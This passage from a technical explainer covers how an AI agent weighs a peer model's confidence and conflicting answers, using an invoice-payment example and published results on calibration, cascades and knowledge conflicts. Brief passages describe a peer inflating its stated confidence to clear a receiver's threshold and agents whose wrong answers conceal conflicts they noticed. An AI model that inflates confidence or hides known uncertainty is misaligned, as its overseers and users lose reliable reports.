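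### Correcting a peer's confidence from past results

The receiver can learn how often a peer is right when it states a confidence of 0.9 if it keeps the peer's earlier answers and later finds out which were correct. Suppose the invoice reader gave the paying agent 100 earlier amounts with a confidence of about 0.9, and 70 of them were correct. The paying agent should then treat a new 0.9 as 0.7. This method, called histogram binning, groups past answers into ranges of stated confidence and replaces a new stated confidence with the observed accuracy in its range.

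With 70 right answers out of 100, the true rate could plausibly lie between 0.60 and 0.78. With 7 out of 10, it could lie between 0.40 and 0.89, a range too wide to be much use. Binning also gives no estimate for a confidence the peer has never stated before.

*Platt scaling* uses all of the past answers at once. It fits a curve with two parameters, A and B:

P(right) = σ(A·s + B)

Here s is the peer's score and σ is the logistic function, which turns log-odds back into a probability. Suppose the receiver enters the stated confidence as log-odds and the fit gives A = 0.5 and B = −0.25. A stated 0.9 has log-odds of 2.20, which the fit changes to 0.85, or a probability of 0.70. The same fit turns a stated 0.6 into 0.49 and a stated 0.99 into 0.89. If the peer's confidence has no relation to its accuracy, A comes out near zero and every answer gets the peer's average accuracy, which is correct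 because the average is then all the receiver knows.

*Beta calibration* adds a third parameter:

log-odds of being right = c₁·ln(s) − c₂·ln(1−s) + c₀

In this formula, s is the stated probability itself. When c₁ equals c₂, the formula is the same as Platt scaling on log-odds. When they differ, the correction can be strong near 1 and weak near 0, which suits a peer whose high stated probabilities are too high but whose low ones are about right. The receiver needs more past answers to fit the extra parameter well.

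Any such correction is reliable only for answers like those in the record. Lin and Hooi fitted Platt scaling to answers that models gave before a debate. On the questions used for fitting, which came from a set of hard arithmetic problems, it cut GPT-4o-mini's calibration error from 57.4 percentage points to 2.1. When GPT-4o-mini debated Llama 3.1 70B over new questions from the same set, the error on the final answers was 22.6 points with Platt scaling and 37.0 without it. The 2.1-point error is low partly because the researchers fitted and measured on the same data, but the debate probably also changed how accurate answers at a given confidence were.

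The record can also mislead if the paying agent checks only the answers it doubts, because it then never learns whether the answers it accepted were correct. It should check a random sample of those too.

### Why raw figures from two models are not comparable

Suppose another invoice reader gives 2,400 at a confidence of 0.8. The paying agent cannot conclude that the reader with 0.9 is more likely to be right. If the other reader's answers at 0.8 are right 85% of the time, its answer is the stronger evidence despite the lower confidence. Sánchez also had models read values from charts. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both stated an average confidence of about 98, but Sol was right 97% of the time and Gemini 84%.

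Lin and Hooi measured how much this matters when models disagree. In their system, ConfMAD, two models give their first answers and then debate for two rounds, during which they also see each other's confidence. The system returns the final answer of the more confident model. The table shows how often the right model was the more confident one in first-round cases where the answers differed and one was right.

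| Questions | Models | Source of confidence | Raw | After Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard arithmetic (BIGGSM) | GPT-4o-mini, Phi-4 | Token probabilities | 22% | 82% |
| Hard arithmetic (BIGGSM) | GPT-4o-mini, Phi-4 | Own report | 51% | 83% |
| Academic subjects (MMLU) | GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B | Token probabilities | 44% | 62% |
| Academic subjects (MMLU) | GPT-4o-mini, Phi-4 | Own report | 67% | 66% |
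| Competition mathematics (MATH) | GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B | Token probabilities | 82% | 82% |

On the arithmetic problems, raw token probabilities pointed to the wrong model in nearly four out of five cases. GPT-4o-mini was much more overconfident than Phi-4, so it usually had the higher probability even when it was wrong. Correcting each model's probabilities separately takes into account that Phi-4 was the stronger model on this set (76% right alone, against 63%), so part of the recovery probably has little to do with individual questions. The percentages leave out ties, which were more common in some settings than in others, so the two columns don't always cover the same disagreements.

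Sharing confidence usually made the debates more accurate. On the academic questions, GPT-4o-mini and Phi-4 reached 80.5% without confidence, 80.1% with raw token probabilities and 83.5% after Platt scaling. Some of the gain arose because, without confidence figures, the system chose at random when the two answers differed. But the debaters' own answers also improved. On a set of varied reasoning tasks, Llama's final answers were right 75.1% of the time with corrected token probabilities and 69.3% without confidence. Correction made almost no difference to accuracy in competition mathematics, and on the hard arithmetic Phi-4 alone still did better than any of its debates with GPT-4o-mini.

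*Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (2026) tries to merge two peers' confidence figures into one. Merging them also raises the question of whether the peers' errors are independent.

### Training models to state and use confidence

A well-calibrated confidence score doesn't help if the model receiving it misreads it. In a debate that Lin and Hooi print in full, one model defers to its opponent's "high confidence score of 92", although the opponent had stated 85 and then 84. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, therefore trained models both to state confidence and to use it.

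In a simple mathematical model of debate, each agent keeps a tally for every possible answer and adds one to an answer's tally each time it reads that answer. An agent's expected belief in the right answer then stays the same from round to round, so debate neither helps nor harms on average. If agents instead weight each count by the confidence stated with the answer, the expected belief in the right answer rises. The proof depends mainly on the assumption that more confident answers are, on average, more likely to be right, and the debates in *More Debate, Same Evidence* barely met it.

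Training is meant to make the assumption true. The models rated their confidence from 0 to 10, which the researchers converted to a number w between 0 and 1. Leaving out scaling constants, the reward for confidence was

z·log(w) + (1−z)·log(1−w)

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that states 0.9 loses 0.11 if it is right and 2.30 if it is wrong. Like the Brier score, this is a proper scoring rule, so exaggeration lowers the expected reward. A second term rewarded the model for giving the right answer after reading the others' answers and confidence.

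Zhu and colleagues tested two small open-weight models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, in debates between five copies of the same model. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions that they had not used in training, Llama scored 35.2% when the copies stated their confidence during debate, against 29.0% for a majority vote without debate. Qwen scored 35.0% and 33.5%. On the full MMLU set, the gains were 0.9 and 0.5 points.

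A better test of confidence itself is their comparison with models trained only to pick the best answer from those they read, with no reward for calibration. When both versions started from a deliberately varied set of answers, the version with confidence did better in 15 of 16 comparisons. On GPQA, though, its lead was 0.8 points for Qwen and 0.2 for Llama, so nearly all of Llama's gain there came from something other than the confidence reward. These results show that training can make confidence more useful within a group of identical small models, but a paying agent and an invoice reader from different companies have not been trained together in this way.

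### When to act and when to check

How high must the corrected probability be? Let b be what the agent gains by acting on a right answer and h what it loses by acting on a wrong one, both compared with holding the payment. If the answer is right with probability p, acting is worth on average

p·b − (1−p)·h

Holding is worth zero, so the agent should act when this value is positive, which happens when

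p > h / (b + h)

The *confidence threshold* is the probability of being right above which the receiver acts on an answer. Suppose paying the right amount on time saves the company 1 unit, and correcting a wrong payment costs it 19. The threshold is then 19/20, or 0.95.

The agent may also be able to check. Suppose a call to the supplier costs v and always reveals whether the amount is right, and the agent pays only if it is. Checking is then worth p·b − v. Acting without a check is better only if

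p·b − (1−p)·h > p·b − v, which simplifies to (1−p)·h < v

The left side of the simplified condition is the expected loss from a wrong payment, and a check is worth making when it costs less than that. If v is 0.5, p must be above 1 − 0.5/19, or about 0.974, to justify paying without a check. Checking is better than holding when p·b is greater than v, which here means p is above 0.5.

| Probability that 4,200 is right | Pay unchecked | Check first | Hold | Best choice |
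|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | −11.00 | −0.10 | 0 | Hold |
| 0.70 | −5.00 | 0.20 | 0 | Check |
| 0.90 | −1.00 | 0.40 | 0 | Check |
| 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0 | Check |
| 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0 | Pay unchecked |

At 0.7 the agent should check the invoice. It would also have checked if it had taken the 0.9 at face value, so the correction changes the value of the check but not the decision. The correction would have mattered if the reader had stated 0.98, because an agent that believed this figure would pay unchecked. The Platt curve above corrects 0.98 to about 0.85, and at that probability paying would lose 2.1 units on average. To reach a corrected 0.974, the reader would have to state 0.9996, so in practice no confidence it states should persuade the agent to pay such an invoice unchecked.

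An answer at 0.96 is above the plain threshold of 0.95, but checking it is still the better choice. The plain threshold applies only when no check is available or checks cost too much. With these costs, a check that costs 0.95 or more is not worthwhile at any probability.

In the 1950s, the engineer C. K. Chow worked out a rule of this kind, now called Chow's reject rule, for machines that read printed characters. If the penalty is 1 for an error and t for refusing to answer, the machine should answer only when its probability of being right is at least 1 − t. The same rule applies to the choice between paying without checking and checking first, with t equal to v/h.

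Real checks can be more or less useful than this. If the supplier also tells the agent the correct amount, the agent can pay it whatever the reader's answer was. Checking is then worth 0.5 at every p and always beats holding. But a check that missed a tenth of wrong amounts would turn the gain of 0.20 at p = 0.7 into a loss of 0.37, and the agent would do better to hold. At that probability, checking beats holding only if the check misses fewer than about 3.5% of wrong amounts. A second language model asked to look over the invoice may well miss more than that.

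### Thresholds in model cascades

Developers already use confidence thresholds to save money. In a model cascade, a cheap model answers first and passes the question to a more expensive one if its confidence is too low. *From Deferral to Learning* (2025) gives each model a deferral function that returns 0 to answer and 1 to pass the question on. The paper cites earlier work in which a cascade cut the use of the strongest model by up to 82.5%. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a related design that sends each question to the cheapest agent whose confidence is above a threshold.

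The next model in a cascade is not a perfect check, since it can be wrong too. Let q be its probability of being right on the question and v the extra cost of asking it. If the cascade has to give some answer, passing the question on pays when

(q − p)·(b + h) > v

Low confidence in the cheap model is therefore not enough reason to pass a question to a larger one. If both models are right only 40% of the time on some type of question, using the larger one adds cost without improving accuracy. In *Is Escalation Worth It?*, Bouchard (2026) found that two-model cascades raised average accuracy by 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points over the best single model. Whether a third or fourth model helped seemed to depend on how well the confidence score separated right answers from wrong ones for the current model compared with the later models.

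A developer can set the confidence threshold without first calibrating the model. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) had a small and a large model each make the same 2,100 scoring decisions in an educational assessment, then tried every threshold from 0.01 to 0.99 on the stored results. It chose the cheapest threshold that kept the cascade's performance close to the large model's. This method uses only the order of the confidence figures, so uniform overconfidence doesn't affect it. The method failed for one small Gemini model, whose confidence figures were so close together that no threshold brought the cascade near the large model's performance.

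*Conformal Cascade* (2026) replaces the confidence threshold with a set of candidate answers. The developer picks a maximum error rate, such as 5%, and uses past questions to decide how many candidates each set must include to stay within that rate. The cascade accepts an answer if it is the only one in the set, and passes the question on if there are several. A maximum error rate is easier to explain to a user than a confidence cutoff. The method relies on new questions resembling the past ones.

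### Why one fixed threshold fails

Even for a single peer, the right threshold changes with the stakes. Filing the supplier's name under the wrong heading might do no more harm than filing it correctly does good, which gives a threshold of 0.5. The payment needs 0.95 or more. A developer who sets 0.8 for everything makes the agent too cautious about the filing and too bold about the payment.

The meaning of a stated confidence also changes with the task. GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence of about 98 on both the charts and the folder of financial documents, but it was right 97% of the time on the charts and 83% on the documents, even when the folder held only relevant ones. A threshold of 0.95 tested on charts would let through almost all of the wrong document answers. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports something similar for a cascade that looks for different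 types of false statement. For three types, accuracy peaked when the first model passed 20% to 30% of items to the next. For another type, passing items on made the result worse at every rate the researchers tried.

Some systems lower the threshold for difficult questions. Krishnan (2025), in *Beyond Component Strength*, required a confidence above 0.50 for simple questions and only 0.35 for difficult ones, to reduce needless refusals. The derivation above does not support this as a general policy, because difficulty already lowers p, and a wrong payment costs the same whether the invoice was hard to read or easy. A lower threshold makes sense if the model understates its confidence on hard questions, as happened in ConfidenceBench, where the stronger models stated 25% on the unknowable questions but guessed right far more often. Recalibrating the stated confidence for that type of question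 would address the problem more directly.

An update to the peer can also make a threshold obsolete. From Claude Opus 4.1 to 4.5, accuracy in ConfidenceBench rose by seven points, while calibration error grew from 0.124 to 0.141. The error then fell to 0.069 in Opus 4.6, so a correction fitted to Opus 4.5 would probably make Opus 4.6 look less reliable than it is. Since the receiver usually can't see when an outside agent changes, it has to keep checking a sample of answers and give recent results more weight. Justifying a high threshold takes many checks. To be 95% confident that a peer's answers of a given kind are right more than 97.4% of the time, the receiver needs about 113 correct answers in a row, and it has to start again after an update.

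All of this assumes that the peer is at least trying to report its confidence truthfully. An agent whose operator earns a fee for every accepted answer has a reason to state 0.96 once it learns that the receiver's threshold is 0.95. Wording can also affect whether a model accepts a claim. Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, gave 16 open-weight models false claims in different wordings. The models adopted claims significantly less often than average when the wording included "might", and significantly more often when it included a command such as "remember that" or an appeal to an authority. The claims came from users, not from other AI systems, and the largest model had about 30 billion parameters. If the pattern holds for peers, a peer that hedges honestly will have less influence than one that carelessly states its answer without hedging.

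A receiver can use a peer's past results to correct for consistent exaggeration. But if the peer states 0.96 for everything, the correction only gives its average accuracy, and the receiver can no longer tell which answers to check. Paying the peer a fee based on a proper scoring rule would remove its incentive to exaggerate. A peer that is right 70% of the time has an expected Brier score (lower is better) of 0.21 if it states 0.7 and 0.28 if it states 0.96, so exaggerating would reduce its fee. But the receiver would have to find out the truth often enough to keep score. The fee would also have to be large compared with what the peer could gain from a single false answer, because one large invoice may be worth more to a dishonest peer than all the fees it would lose.

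## When a peer contradicts what the receiver already knows

So far the paying agent has judged the invoice reader's answer of 4,200 euros by the form of the reply and by how often the reader is right. But the agent's ledger shows 2,400 euros for the same invoice. *Own knowledge* is what the receiver can state from its training or records before it reads the peer's answer. A *contradiction check* compares the peer's answer with that knowledge before the receiver uses the answer.

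The check can show that 4,200 and 2,400 cannot both be right, but finding out which figure is wrong takes further evidence. Much of the research on this problem concerns systems that always favour the same side instead of looking for that evidence.

### Finding a real contradiction

The receiver should record its own answer before it reads the peer's. The paying agent already has one in its ledger, but a receiver that answers from its training has to write one down first, since another answer in the prompt can change what a language model reports. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), the open-weight model gpt-oss-120B answered questions after seeing a number meant to sway its estimate. The number typically had no effect on general-knowledge questions, but when the model was asked about invented quantities, which it could know nothing about, it returned the number almost unchanged.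 The paper points out that this may be reasonable, because the number was the only information available. But a receiver that reads 4,200 first and then confirms it may never have had a view of its own. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) similarly notes that the direct way to keep earlier scores from influencing models that grade answers is to remove the scores.

Recording an answer first has a drawback, because a model tends to keep an answer it can see is its own. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models two-option questions about the latitude of cities. They then showed each model an answer attributed to a fictitious language model with a stated accuracy. Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% of the time when it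 was shown, though some of the changes in the hidden condition were just variation between runs. A receiver could probably avoid most of this bias by storing its answer outside the conversation and having ordinary code, or a fresh model call that isn't told whose answer is whose, compare the two answers, but the study did not test this.

Next, the receiver breaks both answers into separate claims and compares them one by one.

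| Claim | Invoice reader | Ledger | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice | 1138 | 1138 | Agree |
| Currency | Euros | Euros | Agree |
| Date | Invoice of 3 March | Entry of 5 March | Compatible |
| Amount | 4,200 | 2,400 | Differ |
| What the amount covers | Invoice total | Not recorded | Unclear |

The last row could resolve the disagreement. If the company has already paid 1,800, then 4,200 is the invoice total, 2,400 is the balance due, and both figures are right. Differences in dates or units can also explain a mismatch. A ledger entry made before 3 March might have been an estimate. If the ledger had been in pounds, the agent would have had to convert before comparing, although no recent exchange rate would turn 2,400 pounds into 4,200 euros. If the agent finds no earlier payment and only one version of the invoice, the contradiction is real.

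A receiver that treats every difference between answers as an error by one side will often be wrong. Search results often appear to conflict, and *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025) sorts sets of results into five classes: no conflict, complementary answers that can all be correct, conflicting opinions, outdated information and misinformation. In a collection of 458 queries labelled this way, *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (2026) counts 161 without conflict, 115 with complementary answers, 115 with conflicting opinions, 62 with outdated information and only 5 with misinformation. The queries came partly from datasets about places and dates, so the counts don't show how often each class occurs in ordinary searches. Misreadings also probably cause a larger share of disagreements between two AI systems than between web pages.

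Models also miss real conflicts. *KC-Bench* (Lyu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models 238 simulated tasks, each with one planted conflict. The model had to notice the conflict and avoid revealing or changing protected data. In one group of tasks, the user stated something false about the world, for example that sushi comes from Korea, and asked for an import tariff on that basis. In another, the user's email address matched a customer record but the name did not. In a third, the model's tools returned both an expired and a current contact record. Gemini 3 Flash succeeded in 80% of the contact tasks but only 7% of the false-premise tasks. The best scores in the three groups were 68%, 73% and 80%, each from a different model. Some models that missed a mismatched name then queried or revealed the (synthetic) customer's private record.

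Of these, the mismatched name is most like the invoice, because in both the agent has to compare an incoming claim with a stored record. Ordinary code can make that comparison once the two answers are in separate fields.

### Why no fixed rule settles it

Pham Van and Tran (2026) argue in *Don't Pick a Winner* that any rule of always believing the same source fails in some setting, and that better tuning can't repair it. Telling the agent always to believe the reader, or always to believe the ledger, would be such a rule. They study retrieval-augmented generation, in which software fetches text and adds it to a model's prompt, so their two sources are the retrieved text and what the model learned in training. Their argument should apply equally well to a peer's answer, but that is an inference, since they tested only retrieved facts and documents.

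In their setup, a system scores 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Their first proposition is the same threshold rule, with a threshold of one half because a wrong answer loses as much as a right one gains. It assumes that the system has a calibrated probability for every candidate answer.

In a conflict at most one side is right. For a peer and a receiver, Bayes' rule gives

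P(peer right | E) / P(receiver right | E) = (ρₚ / ρᵣ) · P(E | peer right) / P(E | receiver right)

Here ρₚ and ρᵣ are the shares of conflicts in which the peer and the receiver are right, and E is the receiver's evidence about this particular conflict. The posterior odds are the prior odds times the strength of the evidence. The prior odds depend on how often each source is right in this kind of work, so the receiver can't learn them by reading the conflict more carefully.

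The second proposition concerns rules that ignore the prior. Let π be the share of cases in which the text's answer is right. A rule fixed in advance has one average score, S(1), when the text is right and another, S(0), when it is wrong. Its overall score is therefore

S(π) = π·S(1) + (1 − π)·S(0)

which is a straight line in π. Always following the text gives 1 at one end and −1 at the other. A decision-maker who knows π can use whichever rule is best at that point, so the best attainable score is a curve that touches or lies above every line. A fixed rule can be optimal over part of the range, but once it stops being optimal, it loses to a system that adjusts. The proof assumes that settings differ only in π, so that right texts look the same everywhere and so do wrong ones. This assumption, known as label shift, would fail for a peer that makes crude errors on one company's invoices and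 subtle errors on another's.

The third proposition is that the size of the disagreement can't indicate which side erred. If the ledger had shown 4,200 and the reader 2,400, the gap would still be 1,800. The swapped digits don't settle it either, because they suggest that someone probably made a copying error, but it could have been either side.

If a signal is statistically independent of which side, if either, is right, no rule that uses it can score higher on average than the best rule that ignores it. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer −1 and abstaining 0, and that the peer is right in 60% of conflicts, the receiver in 30% and neither in 10%. Always taking the peer's answer then scores 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average, and always taking the receiver's scores 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. A rule that uses the signal to choose between the peer's answer, the receiver's answer and abstaining gets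 a weighted average of the three scores, which cannot exceed 0.2.

The proposition assumes that the signal is unrelated to who is right, but the receiver's records may show that it is related. If the invoice reader sometimes drops a decimal point while the ledger clerks make only small errors, a hundredfold gap suggests that the reader is wrong. An absurd figure, such as a bill of 420,000 for a box of paper, is also evidence against whichever source gave it, including the ledger.

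The last two propositions apply to the system Pham Van and Tran built, which writes down what the model knows as short notes and attaches a confidence to each. The fourth proposition derives the confidence that earns the highest expected reward. In log-odds, this confidence equals the note's probability of being true plus a constant that depends on how useful the note is and how harmful a false one would be. With their settings, a useful note with a probability of 0.5 gets a stated confidence of 0.67, and a peripheral one gets 0.2. The result assumes that the probability is calibrated and that the developer has chosen sensible rewards. It also means the stated confidence is deliberately uncalibrated.

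The fifth proposition says how to adjust when the share of right texts changes from π₀, the share during training, to π:

log-odds(new) = log-odds(old) + log-odds(π) − log-odds(π₀)

When 25% of texts are right, an answer from the text might have a 0.40 probability of being right. The adjustment raises that probability to 0.75 when 60% of texts are right. It is exact if the old probability was calibrated and label shift holds. Without label shift, it still moves the probability in the right direction.

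### The GRACE experiment

To test these predictions, Pham Van and Tran built GRACE, a set of questions that come with facts from Wikidata, a public database of linked facts. Each question appears with four versions of the facts, which the researchers call context states:

- clean, with the correct facts;
- broken, with one fact on the path to the answer missing;
- wrong branch, with false facts in place of the correct ones;
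- competing, with the correct and the false facts together.

The question and what the model knows stay the same across the four, so any change in the answers comes from the text. The main tests used 675 questions and two open-weight models, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and the older and smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Without any text, Qwen was right on 43.4% of the questions and wrong on 44.6%, so relying on its memory by default would also have been unreliable.

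The models rarely used what they knew after reading a false text. On questions they had answered correctly without any text, Qwen was right only 8.2% of the time and Llama 12.0% when the text gave false facts, although the prompt allowed both to rely on their own knowledge. Qwen gave a wrong answer in 72% of these cases, mostly by copying the false fact, while Llama abstained in 68%.

Pham Van and Tran then had each model write down its own knowledge as notes before answering. Each model did this six times, because a model tends to repeat facts it has learned and vary its guesses. On the same questions with false facts, Qwen was now right 67.0% of the time and Llama 32.2%. The gain seems to come from the whole system, which also scores the notes, reads both sources and chooses an answer. But removing the notes lowered the overall score by 21.7 points with Qwen and 14.4 with Llama. The models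 wrote the notes with the retrieved facts in view, so the experiment doesn't show what a fully independent first answer would add.

The scores below, all with Qwen, are the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. They are calculated from the published results for clean and wrong-branch texts and the system's published lead over the best alternative.

| Method | 25% of texts right | 50% | 75% | 90% |
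|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reader (sees question and text) | −30 | 3 | 37 | 57 |
| USC (picks the most consistent of several answers) | −25 | 7 | 39 | 59 |
| Astute RAG (starts from the model's memory) | 4 | 16 | 28 | 35 |
| Full system, told the true share | 30 | 37 | 51 | 62 |

The first three rows each follow a straight line, as the second proposition predicts. Astute RAG is the best of the three when half the texts or fewer are right, but falls well behind when most are right. The full system leads throughout, although at 90% its lead is too small to be statistically significant. But it had the advantage of being told the true share, which a real receiver would have to estimate.

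Two simpler methods failed. Deleting the claims the model judged false worked no better than deleting claims at random, even though its judgements were fairly accurate. Labelling individual retrieved claims with the model's confidence in them lowered performance by one to four points, apparently because low confidence could mean either that a claim was false or that the model lacked the information to judge it. These results suggest that a receiver should leave the peer's answer unchanged and put its own answer next to it.

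### Amplifying the text when it disagrees

*Context-amplifying decoding* shows what happens when a developer ignores the third proposition. At each step, the model computes scores for the next token twice, once with the retrieved text and once without. The software then combines them:

score = (1 + α) · score with text − α · score without text

A positive α pushes the output towards whatever the text made more likely. CAD, an early version, uses a fixed α, which Pham Van and Tran set to 1. AdaCAD sets α at each step to the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of how far apart the two probability distributions are. The reasoning is that a large difference means the text contains information the model lacks.

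A large difference can equally mean that the text is false. With Llama, α averaged 0.284 at the first token when the facts were correct and 0.335 when they were false. Among the false texts it was 0.345 if the model knew the right answer and 0.343 if it did not. The measure therefore detected false texts, weakly, but carried no information about whether the model's own answer was better. The researchers looked closely at 267 cases in which the facts were false and Llama knew the answer:

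| Outcome | Plain reader | CAD | AdaCAD | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 20% | 48% | 70% | 17% |
| No answer | 68% | 41% | 18% | 51% |
| Right answer | 12% | 11% | 13% | 32% |

Amplification mostly turned abstentions into wrong answers. But when the facts were correct, AdaCAD scored higher with Llama than any other method, so it would be a sensible choice for a text that is nearly always right.

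A developer can also push a model the other way. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025) adjusts a few internal components of a model to favour either its memory or the text. This worked well in both directions with small open-weight models. The developer still has to choose the direction beforehand, which requires the prior. Such methods also need access to the model's internals or token scores, which a company that rents a commercial model usually doesn't have.

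### ClashEval and the limits of the evidence

The tendency to adopt false text is not new. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested six models on 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places. Each question came with a document that contained either the correct answer or one altered by a small or large amount. The table shows what three of the models did when only the document or only the model's own answer was right.

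| Model | Model right, document wrong: adopted the document's answer | Document right, model wrong: kept its own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus (2024) | 31% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 63% | 6% |

The models adopted a changed value less often the further it was from their own answer. The maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitated patients is 30 mg. GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory, and it accepted 45 mg from an altered document but rejected 300 mg. The models were also more likely to adopt the document's answer when their own had a low token probability. Both tendencies are sensible, but neither helps much with the error the models are most likely to accept, which is a plausible figure on a subject they know only moderately well, such as an invoice amount of 4,200 instead of 2,400.

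Pham Van and Tran used ClashEval to test their finished system on unfamiliar material, with their hypotheses fixed in advance. With Llama, the system beat the plain reader by 11 points and AdaCAD by 21, but still scored −29. A method that ignored the document and often abstained did better, at −9.5, because 89% of the documents contained a changed answer. The system's probabilities also transferred badly, averaging 0.49 for answers that were right 18% of the time. A receiver with no reliable knowledge of a subject gains nothing by consulting its own knowledge. On yes-or-no questions about housing law, where the model's own answers were wrong 60% of the time, the system scored 2.0 with Qwen, compared with 11.4 for the plain reader.

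Both experiments used retrieved text, so it is risky to apply their percentages to peers. A peer's reply is usually shorter than a document and may include a stated confidence. A peer can also answer a follow-up question, such as where on the page the 4,200 appears. The arithmetic for combining a prior with evidence carries over to peers much better than the percentages do.

### Working out the invoice

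Suppose the company has settled 50 past disagreements between the invoice reader and the ledger. The invoice reader was right in 30, the ledger in 15 and neither in 5, which gives prior probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The invoice reader's overall accuracy of 70% would be the wrong starting point, because it includes the easy invoices on which the two agree.

The agent then finds a purchase order for 2,400. In the company's past cases, a purchase order matched the ledger's figure 80% of the time when the ledger was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong, for instance because the order changed after someone entered it.

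| Who is right | Prior | Chance of a matching order | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice reader (4,200) | 0.60 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| Ledger (2,400) | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.63 |
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

Each posterior is its product divided by the sum of the products, 0.38. Before the agent found the order, the reader was twice as likely to be right as the ledger. The order is four times as likely to exist if the ledger is right than if the reader is, so the ledger is now twice as likely to be right as the reader.

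A probability of 0.63 favours 2,400 but is far below the 0.95 required to pay it. Paying the midpoint, 3,300, would be worse, since nobody claims that the company owes that amount. With the costs used earlier, it is worth calling the supplier. If the agent can't call, it could look for other documents, such as a delivery note or a signed quote. One more document as strong as the purchase order, and independent of it, would raise the probability of 2,400 to 0.87, and a second would raise it to 0.96.

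Independence matters even for the first document. If a clerk typed the ledger entry from the purchase order, the two would nearly always match, whether or not the supplier billed that amount. With a match probability of 0.95 in every case, the posteriors would equal the priors and the reader would still lead. The agent should therefore find out where the ledger entry came from before counting the order as evidence.

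The prior matters just as much. If the reader had been right in 80% of past conflicts and the ledger in 10%, the same purchase order would leave the reader more likely to be right, at 0.62 to 0.31. Real priors vary even more. Cheng, Pan and Amiri (2025), in *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs*, had models answer test questions once from memory and once with tools such as calculators. When the two answers differed, the results were as follows.

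| Model | Tool-based answer right | Memory right | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 59% | 19% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 51% | 19% | 30% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 31% | 43% | 26% |
| Groq-Llama-3 8B | 1% | 46% | 53% |

The models are old and the tool-based answers include the models' own mistakes in using the tools, which probably explains most of the last row. But no single preference for tool or memory would suit all four. In at least a fifth of the conflicts, neither answer was right, which is twice the share assumed for the invoice. A receiver that considers only the two figures it has will be too sure of whichever one it picks.

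An agent that can't settle the conflict should report it, and current agents often don't. *Accurate but Not Humble* (Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez et al., 2026) examined five agent setups on tasks where the underlying model held a confident but wrong belief. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, was good at noticing conflicts while it worked, but its wrong final answers often didn't mention them. On one set of research questions, an agent based on GPT-5 admitted uncertainty in 1.6% of its wrong answers. With an added instruction to consider other readings of the evidence and name unresolved conflicts, the rate rose to 60.7%, but accuracy fell from 30.1% to 23.2%. That trade is probably worth it for the paying agent, which has to hold the payment anyway while the conflict is unresolved. Its note to the accounts department should give both figures, the source and date of each, and the purchase order.

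### When the peer should win

A receiver that protects its own knowledge from contradiction may be protecting information that is out of date. A language model's training ends on a certain date, and a ledger is only as current as its last entry. *MissingBench-Verified* (Guo et al., 2026) mentions users' reports of models that refuse to believe the current date or recent events even though their tools supply accurate information. The paper is about images and mentions this behaviour only in passing, without measuring it, but the behaviour would be a serious fault in an agent that has to act on current facts.

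The available measurements suggest that models err less often by rejecting correct retrieved text than by accepting false text. In ClashEval, the six models kept a wrong answer despite a correct document 4% to 7% of the time, and gave up a right answer for a false document 31% to 63% of the time. In *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) showed models accurate documents that contradicted their wrong answers. Llama 2 7B and Mixtral 8x7B kept the wrong answer 0.1% to 6.2% of the time, depending on the model and the set of questions. These are old models, and a model that accepts whatever it reads would do well on this test. The models kept a wrong answer more often when it also appeared somewhere in the document. A peer that writes "4,200, not 2,400 as previously recorded" might therefore be less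 persuasive than one that writes only "4,200", though nobody seems to have tested this with peers.

The objection is a good one against a rule that always prefers the receiver's own knowledge. It has less force against weighing the two, because age and reliability are part of what the receiver weighs. The peer's answer should usually win in these cases:

- The fact can change, and the peer's source is newer than the receiver's. The date of the source is what counts, since a peer can repeat an old figure today.
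- The peer looked at the thing itself, while the receiver is recalling it or relying on a copy.
- The receiver's own answer changes when it answers the question several times.
- The peer has won most earlier conflicts of the same kind, and the evidence against it this time is weak.

Suppose the invoice reader now points to a corrected invoice for 4,200, dated 10 March, five days after the ledger entry. The agent should open that document itself, because the reader's description of it isn't independent evidence. If such a correction turns up 90% of the time when the reader is right and 5% of the time otherwise, the probability of 4,200 rises from 0.32 to 0.89. That amount is now more likely than the ledger's, but the payment still has to wait for the supplier's confirmation. Once the supplier confirms the amount, the agent should correct the ledger and add the case to its record of settled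 disagreements, which it uses to set the prior for the next disagreement.

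## What agreement among several AI systems proves

If the paying agent can't reach a supplier, it can show the invoice to another AI system instead. Suppose a new invoice isn't in the ledger yet. The invoice reader gives the amount as 4,200 euros, and its past results put the chance that it is right at 0.7. The agent sends the same scanned page to a second peer, which also answers 4,200 and whose past results also put its chance of being right at 0.7. How much the second answer adds depends on how often the two peers make the same mistake.

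### Why independent agreement is strong evidence

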